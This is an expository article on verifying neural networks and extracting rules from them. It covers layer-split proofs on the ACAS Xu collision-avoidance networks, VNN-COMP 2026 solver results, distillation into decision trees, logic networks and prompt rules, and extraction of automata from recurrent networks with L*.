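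The neural version consists of 45 networks. MathWorks' MATLAB example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* uses the previous advisory and τ to choose which network to load, so each network receives only the other five inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and these 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Gopinath and colleagues' proofs apply only to the network labelled 1_1.

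### A condition halfway through

Let R be a region of inputs, P the post-condition and s a layer property. The rule for splitting the proof is:

if R ⇒ s and s ⇒ P, then R ⇒ P.

For example, suppose we want to prove that the four-neuron network from the earlier sections predicts class 1 whenever x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 0. We take the layer property "C on, D off" as s.

1. In this region, x₁ − x₂ is between 1 and 3 and x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 2, so neuron A outputs 1 to 3 and neuron B outputs 0 to 2.
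2. C's total, 0.5A − 0.2B, is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and D's total, −0.5A + 0.1B, is at most −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. C is on and D is off, which proves R ⇒ s.
3. With C on and D off, y₁ = C is positive and y₂ = −C is negative, which proves s ⇒ P.

Step 3 doesn't use x₁ or x₂, so it also works for other regions. If x₂ is between −3 and −2 instead, neuron B is off, but C is still on and D is still off, so only steps 1 and 2 need repeating.

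Each half of the proof involves fewer neurons than the whole. If s concerns layer 5 of the ACAS Xu network, the front half has to establish whether certain layer-5 neurons are on, which depends on the 200 neurons in the first four layers. For the back half, a solver can treat the outputs of layer 5 as the inputs of a small network with only the 50 neurons of layer 6. The back half may then fail even when the rule is true, because the solver may consider combinations of layer-5 values that no real input can produce.

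Choosing s is the hard part. Adding conditions to s makes s ⇒ P easier to prove, but R ⇒ s becomes harder to prove and may become false. Engineers face the same problem in assume-guarantee reasoning, which verifies a large system one component at a time by making assumptions about the rest. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), which applies this reasoning to systems that contain a neural network, calls finding suitable assumptions the main challenge. Gopinath and colleagues learned them from data.

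### The pattern at layer 5

They ran the network on 384,221 inputs and trained decision trees on the neurons' on and off states, which took 45 seconds per layer. For "clear of conflict", the best pattern in layer 5 covered 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. The best patterns for that advisory in layers 1 to 4 covered between 25,489 and 51,709. For the four turning advisories, no pattern in any of these layers covered more than 2,138 inputs. The method was therefore much better suited to proving that the drone need not turn than to proving that it will turn when it should.

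The support of 109,417 is for the pattern the tree originally proposed. Reluplex could prove that the pattern implies "clear of conflict" only after two rounds of strengthening. The version used in the proofs fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, and the paper does not report how many recorded inputs satisfy it.

Reluplex also proved the 3,600 input properties that the researchers had taken from inside the original pattern. Each proof took about a minute, for a total of about 60 hours of solver time.

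Domain experts confirmed that some of the resulting properties were valid and new to them. One, from a pattern in layer 2, is that if the other aircraft is 48,608 feet away, θ is −3.14 and ψ is −2.83, the advisory is "clear of conflict" whatever the two speeds are. This makes physical sense because the other aircraft is directly behind the drone and flying almost the opposite way, so the two are moving apart. However, the property holds only at those exact distance and angle values.

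### Three proofs

Gopinath and colleagues then chose three properties that other researchers had tried to prove directly with Reluplex. Each states that the network advises "clear of conflict" everywhere in a region. The definitions below are corrected versions of those in the original 2019 publication.

| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 36,000 to 60,760 | 12,000 to 62,000 | above 55,947.691 |
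| Bearing θ | 0.7 to 3.14 | 0.7 to 3.14, or −3.14 to −0.7 | −3.14 to 3.14 |
| Relative heading ψ | −3.14 to −3.13 | −3.14 to −3.135 | −3.14 to 3.14 |
| Drone's speed | 900 to 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| Other aircraft's speed | 600 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |
| Direct proof | 31 minutes | no answer after 12 hours | about 5 hours |
| Split proof | 7 minutes | slowest job 2 h 10 min | slowest job 1 h 30 min |

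In properties 1 and 2, the aircraft are flying in almost exactly opposite directions, and the other aircraft is at least 40° away from straight ahead. In property 3, the other aircraft is far away and much slower than the drone.

For each of the three properties, the researchers looked for the "clear of conflict" pattern that covered the most recorded inputs in the region, and they found the same layer-5 pattern each time. For property 1, it covered all 195 recorded inputs in the region with that advisory. With the strengthened pattern, proving s ⇒ P took 5 minutes and proving R ⇒ s took 2 minutes. Another property whose region satisfies the same strengthened pattern would need only a new proof of R ⇒ s.

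### The extra cases in properties 2 and 3

No single pattern covered the whole region for either of the other two properties. The layer-5 pattern covered 5,276 of 7,618 recorded inputs for property 2 and 256 of 441 for property 3. R ⇒ s was therefore false for both, so the researchers divided each region into cases.

1. For every recorded input in the region that satisfied the layer-5 pattern, they listed the states of all neurons in the first five layers. Each distinct list describes a convex set of inputs. Reluplex then proved that the network advises "clear of conflict" wherever that set overlaps the region. These proofs are fairly easy because only the 50 neurons of layer 6 can still switch.
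2. They found a box inside each convex set, cut the boxes out of the region and divided the remainder into pieces. Reluplex proved the post-condition on each piece.

The two steps cover the whole region because every input in it lies either in one of the boxes covered by step 1 or in one of the pieces covered by step 2. Step 1 took an hour for property 2 and less than 6 minutes for property 3. The times in the table are for the slowest job in step 2.

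Neither step uses s ⇒ P. Every job proves the post-condition directly, and the layer-5 pattern only determines which cases to try first. Property 1 is the only one of the three whose proof has an intermediate step at a hidden layer. All three results still apply to the original network, because Reluplex uses that network's weights throughout.

### Where the savings came from

For Property 1, which has the cleanest comparison, the split proof was about 4.4 times faster than the direct one, or 2.7 times including the 4.5 minutes spent learning patterns for all six layers. But the strengthened pattern fixes 48 of 50 neurons, so R ⇒ s holds only because nearly all of layer 5 behaves identically across the whole region. A region where more of those neurons switch would need a weaker pattern, and Reluplex had been unable to prove the post-condition from the pattern before it was strengthened.

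The times for properties 2 and 3 are harder to interpret because the jobs ran in parallel. The paper gives the running time of the longest job but not the number of jobs or their total running time. For property 3, four jobs of an hour and a half would add up to more than the 5 hours of the direct proof. The result for property 2 is more impressive because the direct attempt had produced no answer after 12 hours.

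Even there, the patterns may not be what helped. Cutting a region into pieces and proving the pieces in parallel can help without any patterns, and the researchers did not report a comparison with plain cutting. The boxes may also have removed very little of the region. Of the 20 boxes the paper lists for this network, 16 allow only one relative heading, at least to the two decimals printed. A completely flat box has no volume, so cutting it out leaves just as much to prove. If the boxes for properties 2 and 3 were similar, step 2 still had to prove almost the entire region.

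### Solvers since Reluplex

Solvers have improved so much that this network is no longer a hard case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the tools α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

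Property 2 appears to be among those 139. MathWorks describes the benchmark's sixth property as "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and checks it on the same network, 1_1. If that property is Property 2, a proof that Reluplex could not finish in 12 hours now takes less than two minutes. The slowest job of the split version took more than two hours.

Some of this is due to hardware, because all three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor. But nnenum, which ran on ordinary processors, also proved all 139 true properties within the limit, although it missed three of the counterexamples. Vibecheck's developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months, and it came second overall.

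α,β-CROWN replaces each ReLU with straight-line bounds, tightens them by optimisation, and divides the problem only if they remain too loose. Bounds alone are not enough for most ACAS Xu properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that never divides the problem, proved 54 of the 139. For these networks, the α,β-CROWN settings that MathWorks uses divide the input region itself and process up to 1,000 pieces at a time. This works well with only five inputs, and amounts to an automatic version of the case split that Gopinath and colleagues arranged by hand.

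Other solvers have automated something close to the front half of the split. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, call a neuron stable if it is always on or always off for every input in the region being checked, so a solver doesn't have to consider both states. Their tool, VeriStable, looks for stable neurons again each time it fixes another neuron's state, because a neuron that can switch in the whole region may be stable in part of it. Together with parallel search and occasional restarts, this let VeriStable solve 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the solver it extends.

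In these terms, the proof of R ⇒ s for property 1 shows that 48 neurons in layer 5 are stable throughout the region. Gopinath and colleagues guessed from data which neurons were stable, then checked the guess with Reluplex. VeriStable instead computes stability from bounds as it runs, so it needs no recorded inputs.

*Learning to Split* (2025) uses machine learning to make a different choice, which neuron a solver should divide the problem on next. It trains a policy by reinforcement learning, starting from demonstrations. The policy solved more problems than the built-in rules of the solver Marabou and took less time on average, with the clearest gains on hard problems.

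Splitting would no longer save the time on ACAS Xu that it did in 2019. Proving s ⇒ P took 5 minutes, longer than any of the three leading tools now needs for a complete proof. A modern solver would prove s ⇒ P faster, but complete proofs are now so quick that splitting could save little time. Splitting might still help with larger networks. The best tool in the 2026 competition solved only 38 of 60 robustness problems about image classifiers, though the problems were chosen partly because α,β-CROWN had struggled with them. Reusing the proof of s ⇒ P could also save time for someone with hundreds of properties to prove about one network, because most solvers start each proof from scratch. Gopinath and colleagues did not test either case.

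A split proof also depends on the solver being correct. In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. They hope eventually to require solvers to output proofs that another program can check. Both halves of a split proof need such a check, since an error in either invalidates the conclusion.

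### Dividing a network by class

In 2026, the NeuralSAT team published a method for verifying networks by assume-guarantee reasoning. Other researchers have tried to reuse proofs across related networks or to verify part of a network separately.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask when a trained network can be divided into meaningful parts at all. They divide it by class instead of by layer. Their method makes one copy of the network for each class and learns which neurons to delete from each copy, without changing the remaining weights. The class whose copy gives it the highest score becomes the prediction. They count the division as successful if it meets three conditions:

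- The combined copies disagree with the original on at most 10% of the inputs closest to a boundary between classes. In practice, these are the 20% of inputs on which the original's top score has the smallest lead.
- For any two copies, the neurons they share make up at most half of all the neurons that either one uses.
- Every copy has lost at least 30% of its neurons.

Only one of the combinations tested met all three conditions: a small version of the language model BERT that sorts texts into 14 categories. Each copy had lost half of its neurons, the copies overlapped by at most 36%, and together they disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the near-boundary inputs. When the same kind of model sorted news into four categories, the copies disagreed with the original on 21.3%. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed. A standard method for deleting individual weights kept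 disagreement on the 14-category task to 1%, but some of its copies were over 99% identical, so it had hardly divided the network.

The paper's introduction states that such a division speeds up verification, but its conclusion leaves the connection to verification for future work. The copies are also altered networks, so, as with any student, a property proved for them applies to the original only where the two agree. Even in the successful case, the copy for the worst category, tested on its own, disagreed with the original on 51% of the near-boundary inputs.

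## Faster and smaller models built from extracted rules

A layer property gives a network's answer before the network has finished computing it, so a program can use the property to skip the remaining layers. Gopinath and colleagues call this distillation, although the word more often means training a separate student network. If a solver has proved the property, stopping early gives exactly the same answers as the full network, whereas a student network's answers may differ.

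### Answering early by rule

Gopinath and colleagues tried early answers on a more accurate MNIST network than the one they had used for proofs. It has eight hidden layers, in this order: two convolutional, one max-pooling, two convolutional, one max-pooling and two fully connected. Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The first pooling layer has 4,608 neurons, each counted as on if its value is above zero.

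1. Record which of the 4,608 neurons are on for each training image, and learn candidate rules from these states with a decision tree, as before.
2. Test the candidates on 5,000 validation images. Keep a rule if its accuracy on the images that satisfy it is above a threshold.
3. For a new image, run the network as far as the pooling layer. If the neurons satisfy a rule, return that rule's class at once. Otherwise, run the remaining layers.

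With a threshold of 0.98, inference took 22% less time, and accuracy on separate test images fell from 0.9943 to 0.9903. At these rates, the faster version makes about 70% more mistakes than the network alone, 97 per 10,000 images instead of 57.

Stopping early on an image can't save more time than the full network takes to process it, so the rules must have answered at least 22% of the images. The 40 additional mistakes are therefore at most 1.8% of the 2,200 or more early answers, which is about what a threshold of 0.98 allows. A lower threshold admits more rules, which saves more time but causes more errors. Rules at the second pooling layer saved less time, since less of the network remained to be skipped, and reduced accuracy less.

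Using proved rules would not have reduced accuracy. If a solver proves that a pattern implies the class 5, the skipped layers would also have produced a 5, so the early answer always matches the full network's. Gopinath and colleagues used tested rules because proofs take a lot of computation and people who distil networks usually accept a small loss of accuracy. Their solver, Reluplex, also couldn't handle this kind of network. Many of the rules would probably have failed a proof anyway, since a single counterexample disproves a rule.

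Rules with little support are risky even after testing. If a rule is right on all 50 validation images that satisfy it, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%.

A rule that has only been tested may be false of the original network, but it is true of the faster version by construction, because the program returns class c whenever the pattern for c appears. The method saves no memory, since the whole network has to stay available for inputs that satisfy no rule, but difficult inputs still get the full computation, which a small student model can't provide.

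### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree that can replace the network altogether. An ordinary tree sends each input left or right. At each branching point of a soft tree, the input x goes right with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·x + b))),

where training sets the weights w and the bias b, and β controls how sharp the decision is. If w·x + b = 1, the probability is 0.73 with β = 1 and 0.993 with β = 5. Each leaf holds a fixed list of class probabilities. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree answers with the list at the most probable leaf.

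Because these probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once, whereas TREPAN and C5.0 choose one test at a time. For each training input, the aim is to minimise

−Σ P(leaf) × Σ T(k) log Q(leaf, k),

where the first sum runs over the leaves and the second over the classes k. P(leaf) is the probability of reaching the leaf, Q(leaf, k) is the leaf's probability for class k, and T(k) is the target probability. (The formula printed in the paper takes the logarithm of a negative number, which must be a slip.) Training on labels sets T to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Frosst and Hinton instead combined the labels with the network's probabilities.

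Without a further penalty, some branching points sent almost every input the same way and stopped learning. The researchers therefore penalised uneven splits. They halved the penalty at each level down the tree because an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom, where each branching point handles only a few classes.

| Task | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with the teacher | Teacher |
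|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 (predicting who wins) | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

On MNIST, training the tree on the teacher network's probabilities removed about 42% of the tree's errors, but the tree still made four times as many as the network. The paper doesn't report fidelity, but the two accuracies imply that the tree and the network agreed on between 95.97% and 97.55% of images.

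The MNIST tree has a depth of 8, so an explanation consists of eight tests, each with 784 pixel weights. People can view the weights as pictures. In a smaller tree, one test only has to tell 3s from 8s, and its picture shows the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The first test in the Connect4 tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

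However, the path to the chosen leaf isn't always a list of conditions that the input satisfies. Suppose the first test sends an input right with probability 0.6, the next test on the right splits evenly, and the next test on the left gives one leaf a probability of 0.9. Each leaf on the right then has probability 0.3, and the most likely leaf on the left has 0.36, so the answer comes from the left even though the first test was more likely to send the input right.

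Frosst and Hinton used only the teacher's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that also uses the network's internal values. It provably finds a decision tree faster than the best known methods for learning one from data, assuming those values encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear way.

### Students made of logic gates

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) uses a student network that is easier to turn into hardware. Its first layer converts numbers into yes-or-no values with learned thresholds. Each neuron in the later layers applies one logical operation, such as "and", to two earlier values, and the last layer counts votes for each class. During training, each neuron is a weighted mixture of eight candidate operations, with eight candidate links for each input, and training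 alternates between choosing operations and choosing links. The finished student keeps one operation per neuron and is already a set of logical rules, so it needs no extraction step.

The training loss is

α T² KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) CE(label, student).

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, CE measures how badly the student predicts the correct label, and α sets the balance between the two. The temperature T divides the class scores before they become probabilities. With scores of 4 and 0, a teacher's probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 1 but 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 4, which makes the less likely class easier to learn from.

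Suh and Jha tested four versions of distillation on 20 datasets and emphasised gains of up to 15 points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Across all the datasets, the teachers averaged 85.5%, students trained only on labels averaged 76.9%, and the four distilled versions averaged between 76.4% and 77.9%. The best version beat the undistilled student on 11 datasets and lost to it on nine. Most of its average gain came from one liver-disease dataset, where balanced accuracy rose from 59.4% to 74.9%. Picking the best of the four versions for each dataset makes distillation look more reliable, but that choice relies on the test results.

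The students usually need hundreds or thousands of times fewer gate operations than their teachers, with or without distillation. Distillation may be more useful for saving training time. On a census dataset, Suh and Jha replaced a 13-hour search for good settings with about three hours of distillation and reached 82.60% accuracy instead of 82.64%.

### Rules on a small chip

Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, distil a network into a smaller one and then extract rules from the student. The student replaces ReLU with Bernstein polynomials, curves whose shape depends on a few learned coefficients. With four coefficients, the curve is

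f(t) = c₀(1 − t)³ + 3c₁t(1 − t)² + 3c₂t²(1 − t) + c₃t³,

where t is the neuron's weighted sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, the coefficients 0, 1, 1 and 0 give f(t) = 3t(1 − t), which rises to 0.75 at t = 0.5 and then falls.

1. The program cuts each first-layer neuron's curve at its peaks, valleys and inflection points, and at regular intervals. Each piece corresponds to a range for the weighted sum and gives the condition lo ≤ w·x + b ≤ hi, a slanted band across the input space.
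2. It labels each band with the student's most common prediction for the training inputs inside it. If too few of those inputs share that prediction, it adds a band from another neuron.
3. It selects rules that cover many new inputs and overlap little with rules it has already chosen.
4. It keeps only the largest weights in each condition and rounds them to 8-bit integers.

If several rules apply to an input, the model uses the one whose training inputs most consistently belong to a single class. If none applies, it uses a small decision tree. The bands come from the network's weights, but the link between a band and a class comes from samples, so the rules are not proved to hold even for the student.

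On the MAGIC task, 44 rules extracted from a distilled student had 84.4% accuracy and 91.8% fidelity, while ECLAIRE needed 396 rules for 84.6% accuracy. Gamal El-Din and colleagues list fidelities of about 89% for DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE, but these are the older study's figures for MB-HIST. The correct MAGIC figures are lower (87.4% for ECLAIRE), which would make the new method's lead in fidelity larger. Distillation contributed little to that lead, since 46 rules from an undistilled Bernstein network had 84.2% accuracy and the same fidelity.

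The comparison is also uneven because ECLAIRE's fidelity is measured against the original ReLU network, while Bern2Edge's is measured against the Bernstein network that produced the rules. If a student agrees with its teacher on 95% of inputs and the rules agree with the student on 92%, then on a two-class task the rules could agree with the teacher on anywhere from 87% to 97% of inputs, depending on how much the two sets of disagreements overlap.

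The researchers ran their models on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. They ran both the rules and the students themselves, with each student neuron's curve stored as a table of 50 values. The table below gives results for Adult, the task of predicting from census data whether someone has a high income.

| Model | Accuracy | Clock cycles per input | Multiplier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
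| Teacher with 8-bit numbers | 84.6% | 40,305 | 273 |
| Student with lookup tables | 84.6% | 70 | 69 |
| Rules with fallback tree | 83.1% | 151 | 30 |

Most of the saving comes from the student network rather than the rules, which take twice as long as the lookup tables but use fewer multipliers. The rules were faster only than a student with 128 hidden neurons. A student with 16 was nearly as accurate as the larger student and much faster than both it and the rules. On a cheaper chip with only 20 multiplier blocks, a set of 29 rules used 16 blocks and took 156 cycles. A lookup-table student with four hidden neurons used 18 blocks, took 61 cycles, drew less power and was about a point more accurate. The main reason to use the rules is therefore that people can inspect them, though each condition still combines up to seven inputs.

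The 29 rules behind the table cover 84% of the test inputs, and the fallback tree handles the rest. With rules from a different student, the fallback tree was reportedly right on 72.1% of the uncovered inputs and the full student on 71.9%. This suggests that the inputs themselves are hard. But the coverage and total accuracy reported for the same settings imply that the tree's accuracy was nearer 60%, so one of the numbers must be wrong.

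Gamal El-Din and colleagues also certified the MAGIC rules against noise. When each input could change by up to 5% of its standard deviation, they certified 42.7% of the test inputs that the rules covered and classified correctly. The figure was 16.0% for the student itself and 12.4% for a ReLU network of the same size. The networks' figures come from loose interval bounds, so the networks may be more robust than they appear. The certificate for the rules may also have a gap. As described, it checks that no equally pure or purer rule with another label can apply after the change, but not that the original rule still applies. If the original rule no longer applies, a less pure rule or the fallback tree could change the answer. These certificates cover only the rules, not the student or the teacher.

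### Rules compiled into a logic model

In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie turn extracted rules back into a neural network. They train a decision tree on the original network's predictions, write each path through the tree as a logical rule, and compile the rules with NeuralLog, a system that builds networks from logic programs. Each comparison in a rule, such as "worst texture > 25", outputs 1 or 0. For two such outputs a and b, the compiled model computes "and" as ab and "or" as a + b − ab.

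The researchers call the compiled model differentiable, meaning that gradient descent could in principle tune it. But a comparison that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent could not move the thresholds, and the model is in effect an ordinary rule set.

They then removed rules in various combinations and measured the effect. They also ranked rules by their Shapley value, a rule's average contribution over all subsets of the other rules.

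| Task | Network | All extracted rules | Rules chosen by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

Deleting rules helped, which is odd because the paths of a decision tree never conflict. Two of the 14 breast-cancer rules have only one condition each. This suggests that the tree became an ordered list, where each rule applies only if all earlier ones fail, and that the compiled model lost this order. The researchers also seem to have compared rule subsets on the same test data they used to measure final accuracy, which may also explain the improvement.

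The paper defines fidelity but reports no value for it. The accuracies imply that the four breast-cancer rules agree with the network on between 86% and 98% of test cases, and the eight diabetes rules on between 50% and 96%. The compiled models took 3 and 18 seconds and used 3.67 and 9.05 MB of memory, but the paper doesn't give these figures for the original networks, so it is unclear whether compiling saved time or memory. Alsowail and colleagues rightly point out that the compiled model can never depart from its rules, but they acknowledge that the tree it came from only approximates the network.

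### Rules written by a large language model

Large language models can write rules in plain English for a smaller model to use. No solver can check such rules, so their value depends on how well the smaller model performs with them. The usual alternative is to fine-tune the smaller model on the larger one's written reasoning, adjusting the smaller model's weights until it produces similar text.

Badhe and Shah (2026), in *Prompt-Level Distillation*, leave the smaller model's weights unchanged and put the rules in its prompt. The teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each training example with its correct label, explains the label and turns the explanation into a general instruction. A program groups similar instructions, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro merges each group into one instruction. The smaller model then applies the instructions to the training data, and Gemini 3 Pro revises them based on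 the smaller model's mistakes. This revision matters because the early instructions can conflict. For example, when a contract requires the return of all information, one instruction was to label a party's right to keep some as contradicted, while another was to label it as not mentioned.

The tasks were identifying the subject of a stereotype (StereoSet), deciding whether a claim follows from a contract (Contract-NLI) and answering logic exam questions (LogiQA). Scores are accuracy for LogiQA and macro-F1 for the other two. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

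| Student | Task | No help | Fine-tuned on teacher's reasoning | Rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | StereoSet | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| | Contract-NLI | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| | LogiQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | StereoSet | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | Contract-NLI | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| | LogiQA | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The rules did better than fine-tuning in all six comparisons, but four of the differences are only 0.01. The gain of 0.03 on LogiQA amounts to about 20 of 651 questions and could be due to chance. Only Gemma's gain on Contract-NLI is clearly large. On that dataset, the student with rules also beat the unaided teacher, which scored 0.77. The rules must therefore contain information from the labels as well as the teacher's knowledge.

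The student has to process the rules with every query. In tests with another student, Gemini 2 Flash, the rules for Contract-NLI were 4,630 tokens (word fragments) long. They barely grew longer when the training data increased from about 1,000 to 7,000 examples. Badhe and Shah expect the method to struggle with tasks such as complex arithmetic, where a model has to work through intermediate steps and can't just apply a rule.

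In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use rules to improve the reasoning that a student model learns from. Their system, EXTC, starts with an empty rulebook. When a rule gives a wrong answer, a language model adds an exception to it, and when no rule covers a case, the model writes a new rule. A search then selects a small set of rules that work well together. A large teacher model reads this rulebook with each training text and gets up to four attempts to reason its way to the correct label. The student, which has 4 billion parameters, learns from the first successful attempt without seeing the rulebook, and then improves further through reinforcement learning.

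In predicting hospital readmission, step-by-step prompting had a macro-F1 of 0.517 without rules and 0.597 with the rulebook. The student model reached 0.620 after distillation and 0.652 after reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues also trained students without the rulebook and found that using it improved macro-F1 in both distillation and the reinforcement learning that followed.

The finished student doesn't consult the rulebook, and the reinforcement learning is meant to take the student beyond it. The rulebook describes the information available to the teacher, although it is presented as an explanation of the whole model. One would have to test separately how closely the student follows any given rule.

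## Automata extracted from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, such as an event log, one symbol at a time, whereas the solver proofs in earlier sections concern networks with a fixed number of inputs. Researchers have used finite automata extracted from recurrent networks to find strings that the networks get wrong and to check properties of the networks.

### From state vectors to states

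A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state vector h. For each symbol x, it computes a new vector from the old one and the symbol, always with the same weights:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After the network processes the last symbol, a classifier accepts or rejects the string based on the final vector. The strings that the network accepts make up its language.

A very small example has one number as its state. It starts at 0, and the network accepts a string if the final value is below 0.5:

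hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ − xₜ) + ReLU(xₜ − hₜ₋₁)

A 0 leaves h unchanged, and a 1 switches it between 0 and 1. On the string "101", h goes to 1, stays there and returns to 0, so the network accepts. Since h takes only two values, each value can become a state. The result is the automaton from the first section that recognises strings with an even number of 1s.

| State | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
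| even (h = 0, the start) | even | odd | yes |
| odd (h = 1) | odd | even | no |

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata from recurrent networks by treating two strings as interchangeable if they leave the network with the same vector. This works because every later step depends only on that vector and the new symbols. The automaton in the table therefore computes exactly the same function as the network.

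A trained network rarely returns to exactly the same vector. One number in the vector might be 0.97 after one string and 0.96 after another, so an extraction method has to group similar vectors. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number into equal intervals and treated every cell of the resulting grid as a state. With 50 numbers and two intervals each, the grid has 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. Other methods group the vectors by clustering. Theory gives a reason to expect clusters. As *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts, Casey proved in 1996 that a network which robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its states to correspond with the automaton. But these methods fix the groups before extraction starts, so the automaton will be wrong if the groups are too coarse and enormous if they are too fine.

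### L* and its two kinds of question

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav avoided this choice by using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown language from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must return a counterexample.

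L* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds an ending that, when added to both, makes the teacher accept one and reject the other. The small network above, used as the teacher, accepts the empty string and "0" but rejects "1", so "1" needs its own state. The network rejects "10", like "1", and accepts "11", like the empty string. Every transition from the two states now leads to one of them, and L* proposes the two-state automaton in the table.

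The first proposal can also be wrong. Suppose the teacher accepts every string that doesn't contain "000". It accepts the empty string, "0" and "1", so L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every string. From the counterexample "000", L* gets a new ending to test, "00". The teacher accepts "00" after the empty string but rejects it after "0", so the two strings need different states. If the language is regular and the teacher always answers correctly, L* ends with the smallest automaton for it. The number of steps grows polynomially with the size of that automaton, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

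Running a recurrent network on a string answers a membership query, but equivalence queries can't be answered this way because the network has infinitely many possible state vectors to compare with the proposed automaton.

### How one conflict ends

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries with a coarse partition of the state vectors. Each block of the partition acts as one state, and the program follows a single vector from each block to find the next block. This gives a second automaton, which the program explores from the start state while tracking the same strings in L*'s proposal. If the network and the proposal classify a visited string differently, that string is a counterexample. L*'s proposals never contain two interchangeable states, so a block that matches two states of the proposal is a conflict, which means the two automata are not equivalent.

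An idealised network can recognise balanced parentheses by counting. Its state starts at 0, "(" adds 1 and ")" subtracts 1. If the count falls below 0, it stays at −1 permanently. The network accepts a string if the count ends at 0. In this example, L* has proposed an automaton that allows no nesting. The automaton's states are "balanced", "one open" and "failed", and a second "(" before the first is closed leads to "failed". The partition of the network's states has three blocks, for negative, zero and positive counts.

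1. The string "(" leads to the positive block and to the state "one open". The string "((" also leads to the positive block, but to the state "failed". This is a conflict.
2. The program looks for an ending that separates the two states and finds ")". The proposal accepts "()" and rejects "(()".
3. It runs the network on both strings. The network also accepts the first and rejects the second, so the proposal is right and the partition is too coarse. The program splits the positive block so that counts of 1 and 2 fall into different blocks, and starts again.
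4. Now "(" and "((" no longer share a block. But "(()" brings the count back to 1, the same block as "(", while the proposal is in "failed". This is another conflict.
5. The ending ")" separates the states again. The proposal accepts "()" and rejects "(())", but the network accepts both. This time the proposal is wrong, and the program returns "(())" to L* as a counterexample.

Every conflict ends in one of these two ways because the proposal and the partition imply different answers for at least one of the two strings, and running the network shows which is wrong. The proposal therefore disagrees with the network on every counterexample this method returns.

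The program starts with all vectors in one block. Most splits add one block, using a support vector machine (a classifier that puts a wide margin between two groups), but the first split cuts the space along ten of the vector's numbers, which gives up to 1,024 blocks. Without such measures, the program could accept a wrong automaton at once. For the network that rejects "000", it would accept the one-state proposal, because every string would stay in the only block and match the only state. The user therefore also supplies one accepted and one rejected string, which the program checks against every proposal.

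### What the method recovered

The Tomita languages are seven standard test cases over the symbols 0 and 1, each recognized by an automaton with at most five states. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU, one of the two most common types of recurrent network, on each language. The method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under 2 seconds.

They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages with three or five letters, whose automata had five or ten states. With a limit of 30 seconds, the method recovered 36 of the languages exactly. According to the detailed results, about ten of those runs reached the limit before the program had accepted the correct automaton. Most of the other automata were larger than the correct ones, with up to 155 states, but agreed with their networks on more than 99% of test strings. In one case, the program accepted an automaton with only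 two states for a five-state language. The average for its group of three implies that this automaton matched its network on about 79% of strings of length 10.

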